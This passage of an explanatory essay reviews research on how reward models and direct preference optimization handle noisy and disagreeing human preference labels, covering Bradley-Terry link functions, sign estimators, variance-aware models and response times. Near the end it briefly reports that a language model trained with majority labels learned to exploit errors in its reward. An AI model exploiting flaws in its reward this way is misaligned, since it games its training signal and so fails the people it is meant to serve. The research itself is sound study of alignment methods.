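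so the Bradley-Terry model gives it the higher reward. Increasing $M$ barely changes the share, which never falls below 51.2%, while the average loss grows without limit. A person who is already almost certain to reject a response can't reject it much more often.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the usual method estimates a weighted average of people's tastes when utility is a weighted sum of features and the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution. Each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, so someone who chooses one side 95% of the time counts about a fifth as much as someone who chooses each side half the time.

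This is a mistake if everyone has the same amount of noise, as the example assumes, but choices can't confirm that. Under that assumption, the minority's near-certainty must come from strong feelings. But the minority would make the same choices if they valued the response only 1 unit less than the other and had a quarter of the noise. The average would then be 0.4 in the response's favour, and the Bradley-Terry ranking would be right. This is the same problem as with Ann and Ben, and here it determines which response the language model learns to write.

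Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found that the amount of noise alone can change which response ranks first. The next table shows how two equally common types of user value three responses in their example. When users differ, direct preference optimization ranks responses by how often each one beats the alternatives in the data, a rule called the Borda count in voting theory. The last two columns give these win rates for ordinary logit noise and for noise twice as large, assuming each response is compared with the other two equally often.

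| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average value | Win rate | Win rate, doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.2% | 44.6% |

With ordinary noise, the method ranks response 1 first, even though response 2 has the higher average. With doubled noise, it ranks response 2 first. More noise helps here because it makes the link closer to a straight line over the relevant gaps, so strong preferences have more influence on the win rates. If the link were exactly straight, the pooled share would depend only on the average gap.

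The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collected. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data and response 3 is rare, raising response 3's share from 2% to 4% is enough to move response 1 ahead of response 2. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar conflict in a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They used the answers to estimate values for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The answer with the highest Borda count was one that no group ranked first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner.

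They also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average value from anonymous pairs. In one short proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's values by 100, and replace 99% of the people with people who are indifferent between all responses. The average value of every response stays the same, but the labels become almost pure coin tosses. This works for every possible ranking, so nearly the same labels are compatible with all of them. Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that pairs are not enough to identify preferences that differ between people, but rankings of three or more responses can be enough.

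### Leaving the link free

If everyone shares one set of rewards and one link, the developer can estimate the link instead of assuming it. Kallus does this without a separate reward model. The scores come from the language model's own probabilities, as in direct preference optimization, but the link can be any increasing function. The constant $\beta$ drops out because rescaling the link can offset any rescaling of the scores.

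There are three versions of the method:

- Profiled optimization (PSPO) adapts Cosslett's estimator. It alternates between fitting the step function to the labels and improving the language model with that function held fixed.
- Orthogonalized optimization (OSPO) adapts Klein and Spady's local average. The method can't tell a set of scores from its exact reverse, so the developer has to check at the end that higher scores go with more wins.
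- Ranking optimization (RSPO) never estimates the curve. It compares one pair of responses with another, using the fact that a pair in which the second response won should usually have the larger gap in favour of the second response.

The ranking version changes the usual training objective only slightly. Let $s_i$ be the score of the preferred response in pair $i$ minus the score of the rejected one. Direct preference optimization minimizes the sum of $\log(1 + e^{-s_i})$ over single pairs. The ranking version minimizes the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)})$ over all pairs of pairs. This loss uses a logistic curve as a convenient approximation, so the method again partly depends on the link.

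After training, the developer adjusts the strength of the change until the model differs from its starting copy by a chosen amount. This sets the scale that the free link left undetermined, so the method only needs to get the ratios between reward gaps right.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated labels whose link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. A gap of 1 gives a share of 98% with no shift, but only 56% with the largest shift, where a gap of 2 gives 94%. In 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 pairs each and ten possible responses, all the methods did well with no shift, but direct preference optimization and the ranking version got worse as the shift grew. The orthogonalized version did best throughout, and the profiled version was less accurate but held steady.

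Kallus also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on labels for 5,000 prompts. The results were similar, but the test had only four repetitions. The ranking version was the most stable of the new methods, while the other two were erratic, even though Kallus mixed 5% of a logistic curve into their links to steady the training. Scores from a reward model served as the true rewards, so the test involved no human preferences.

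These tests show that the methods can work with an unusual link, but annotators' choices may not follow one like it. The simulated noise has two peaks, as if half of the labels were strongly biased towards one response and half towards the other. Heavy-tailed noise would distort the gaps differently, and Kallus did not test it.

The requirement that every pair share the same link is a more serious limit. A free link can absorb heavy tails, lapses, and any mixture of careful and careless annotators that is the same for every pair. It can't absorb noise that is larger for long texts than for short ones, or smaller for two versions of one model than for unrelated models, as in the Chatbot Arena votes. Kallus notes that maximum score would allow such differences, because it assumes only that the majority chooses the response with the higher reward. But when the reward is as flexible as a neural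 network, many very different rewards agree with every majority, so the size of the gaps between rewards can't be recovered.

### Using only the majority

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues applies the idea of maximum score to reward models. It assumes that individual values are symmetric around their average, so for each person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average value, even though the size of the majority is a misleading measure of the gap between the averages.

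The method therefore chooses the reward that agrees with the most labels. Like Horowitz's version of maximum score, it smooths the count of agreements. It does this with a logistic curve that becomes steeper during training. The usual logistic loss would be easier to optimize, but using it would mean fitting the Bradley-Terry model again. As with maximum score, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels.

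To test the method, Aouad and colleagues built 200 personas from the survey answers of real Americans. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They used these probabilities to estimate each persona's values as a weighted sum of 2,880 text features. They then simulated labels from random personas and tried to recover the average weights.

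With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for the usual method and 41° for the sign estimator, where 90° would mean no relation. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the average persona fell from about 12% to 8%. The personas' values were not exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator worked better here even though its main assumption did not fully hold. It also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each, although that method had information about which labels came from the same user.

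The improvement in the angle exaggerates the practical gain. If differences between answers pointed equally often in every direction of the feature space, an angle of 63° would mean disagreement on 35% of pairs. The actual figure was 12%, which suggests that much of the error is in features on which the answers rarely differ. The personas may also disagree less than people do, or in different ways, because one language model answered for all of them.

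The sign estimator also fails in the example that motivates it, where 51.7% of choices favour the response that is worse on average. Values in that population are far from symmetric. The method should therefore help when disagreements are balanced, but not when a minority would suffer badly.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use majorities to improve a policy directly. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

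1. Change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Let the old and new versions act, and ask which results are better.
3. Take a majority vote over several such comparisons.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the new version won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

The method doesn't use the size of the majority, so the link can be any increasing, symmetric and reasonably smooth curve, as long as it is the same for all comparisons. Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve. The error from limited voting shrinks with the fourth root of the number of votes, so halving it takes 16 times as many votes.

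The experiments tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with labels from either a logistic or a linear link. The table gives the final policy's average return (higher is better). The logistic-link version of the algorithm assumes a logistic link when it estimates the size of each difference.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
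|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only (Sign-SZPO) | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Logistic-link version | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Direct preference optimization | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Separate reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points when the link changed, and the logistic-link version lost 388 and 248. Zhang and Ying attribute the other methods' losses to the wrong link, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policy wins and assumes no link, lost 415 points on Hopper. The linear labels probably differed in how informative they were as well as in shape. The separate reward model did badly even when its link was right.

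It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The robots' policies were networks with two layers of 64 neurons, and the theoretical error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The tests also used a single comparison for each update, so they did not include the majority vote.

### Keeping only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model doesn't need correct choice probabilities, and therefore doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. If the developer only wants to pick the best response, any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. They assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in true reward is larger, but don't specify the exact relation.

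The proposed alternative is an ordinary classifier. It treats the two responses in each pair as separate examples, one labeled a winner and the other a loser, and learns to predict from a response's text whether it won. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Any standard classification method works, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the usual paired training.

Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, two data sets, and varying amounts of data and rates of wrong labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, then graded the pick with a stronger "golden" reward model. The classifiers usually did better, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' results got worse more slowly as the error rate rose towards 38%.

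Human labels are probably in the noisier range, because if annotators all had the same tastes, their usual level of agreement would fit an error rate of about 20%.

But these results aren't evidence that the logistic link is wrong. The simulated annotators followed a logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry model lost even though its assumption about the noise was exactly right. The classifiers must have had some other advantage. Perhaps they were easier to train on noisy data. Best-of-500 also depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, not on the gaps between their scores, so the runs can't show what happens when developers train a language model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, where the gaps matter.

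The reward models improved most when Sun and colleagues had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts as well as responses to the same prompt. The improvement was larger when the responses to one prompt were much alike. A golden reward model can easily compare responses to different prompts, but a person asked whether a recipe is better than a proof has many more trade-offs to weigh, so the labels could be much noisier.

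### Modelling unequal noise and tastes

Other methods are designed to model the differences between pairs or people rather than to be robust to them. These methods need more information than one anonymous label per pair.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, return to Thurstone's model, in which every response has its own amount of noise. Their network gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. As with Ann and Ben, doubling both for every response changes no choice probability. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a flexible network could even double both values for one prompt and not for another without changing the probabilities of those choices.

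Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower one only 69% of the time and the higher one still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

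Existing data sets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or with a language model as judge. With HelpSteer3 as training data and DeepSeek's smaller model as judge, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 83.8%, compared with 79.4% for the Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it was 61.4%, compared with 60.9%. With MultiPref as training data, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on PPE-P.

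The gains may come more from the judge than from the noise model. In the main comparison, the Bradley-Terry model did not get the same extra labels, so the two effects can't be separated. Because the thresholds divide a single score from the judge, the fitted standard deviation also partly measures how hard that score is to predict, which may not match how much people disagree.

The variance estimates were still useful for choosing responses. Subtracting a multiple of $s$ from $r$, which penalizes responses of uncertain quality, led to better choices in best-of-N sampling, as judged by a separate reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well each annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In its tests, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

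Shirali and colleagues model differences in taste, and need only two labels from each annotator. If $h$ is the average gap between two responses and $V$ is the variance of that gap between people, the pooled share is approximately

$$\sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $\sigma''$ its second derivative. Direct preference optimization uses only the first term. Suppose half of the annotators see a gap of 2 and the other half see none. The true share is 69.0%, the first term alone gives 73.1%, and the corrected formula gives 68.6%. The correction breaks down when people disagree strongly. If half see a gap of 4 and half a gap of −2, the true share is 55% but the formula gives 32%.

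To estimate $V$, Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict the joint probability of one person's labels on two pairs, then apply it to the case where both pairs are the same. The training data may contain no such repeats, so the estimate depends on the model generalizing correctly from different pairs to identical ones.

If a representative of every type of user labels every pair, an exact method is to keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. If there are $k$ equally common types and each follows logit, the odds that they all choose $y_1$ rather than all choosing $y_2$ are $e^{k\bar{d}}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average gap. This result comes from multiplying logistic odds, so the method depends on the logistic link being right. It also wastes data. If each of four types prefers the same response 70% of the time, they all agree only 25% of the time, and Shirali and colleagues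 prove that with more than three types no consistent training objective of this kind can use the pairs on which they disagree.

Response times could supply information about gaps without extra labels. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate $v$, proportional to the utility gap, and decides when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold $a$. Code the choice $c$ as 1 or −1 and call the decision time $t$. With the noise in the evidence scaled to one, the averages are $E[c] = \tanh(av)$ and $E[t] = (a/v)\tanh(av)$, so

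$$\frac{E[c]}{E[t]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Unlike the share of choices, this ratio doesn't level off at large gaps. When $av$ doubles from 2 to 4, the share choosing the better option rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but the average decision time falls by almost half.

The calculation requires times that measure only the decision, and a threshold that is the same for every person and pair. If thresholds differed, a cautious annotator with a high threshold would take longer to decide and so would seem to see smaller gaps between the options. These conditions are hard to meet with long texts, and recorded times did not improve reward models in the MultiPref experiment.

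### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one label per pair and one score per response, and its training objective is smooth and easy to optimize. A developer who replaces it may have to estimate the link function, accept slower learning, or buy extra labels. Kallus's more flexible methods were erratic in the language model test and offered no clear benefit when the link was logistic.

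A more flexible noise model also helps little without more information. When Fang and colleagues let the noise vary but added no threshold labels, their reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was 78.7% accurate on RewardBench and 60.3% accurate on PPE-P, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model on both.

A wrong link alone often does little harm. It preserves the order of responses that annotators compare directly, and in the two-prompt example, distorting the gaps lost only 2% of the possible improvement. In Zhang and Ying's tests, direct preference optimization lost 3% on Hopper when the link changed, but 43% on HalfCheetah. All these figures come from invented or simulated labels, and the loss with human labels could be larger or smaller.

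Developers can also improve the training labels without changing the formula. If several people judge each pair, each label can be the share of votes instead of the majority's verdict. Fang and colleagues found that vote shares made the Bradley-Terry model's probabilities more accurate in most of their comparisons. They also used the rewards to train a language model. With majority labels, the model soon learned to exploit errors in the reward, while with vote shares it did not deteriorate as quickly. However, training on MultiPref with majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, 75.9% against 71.7%.

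The case for changing the link is weakest where annotators want different things. If 30% of them hate a response that the other 70% mildly like, neither a heavier-tailed link nor one estimated freely from the data would protect the minority, because the pooled labels don't record how strongly anyone feels. A developer who wants to protect that minority has to find out who gave which label, or ask people directly how bad the response is.
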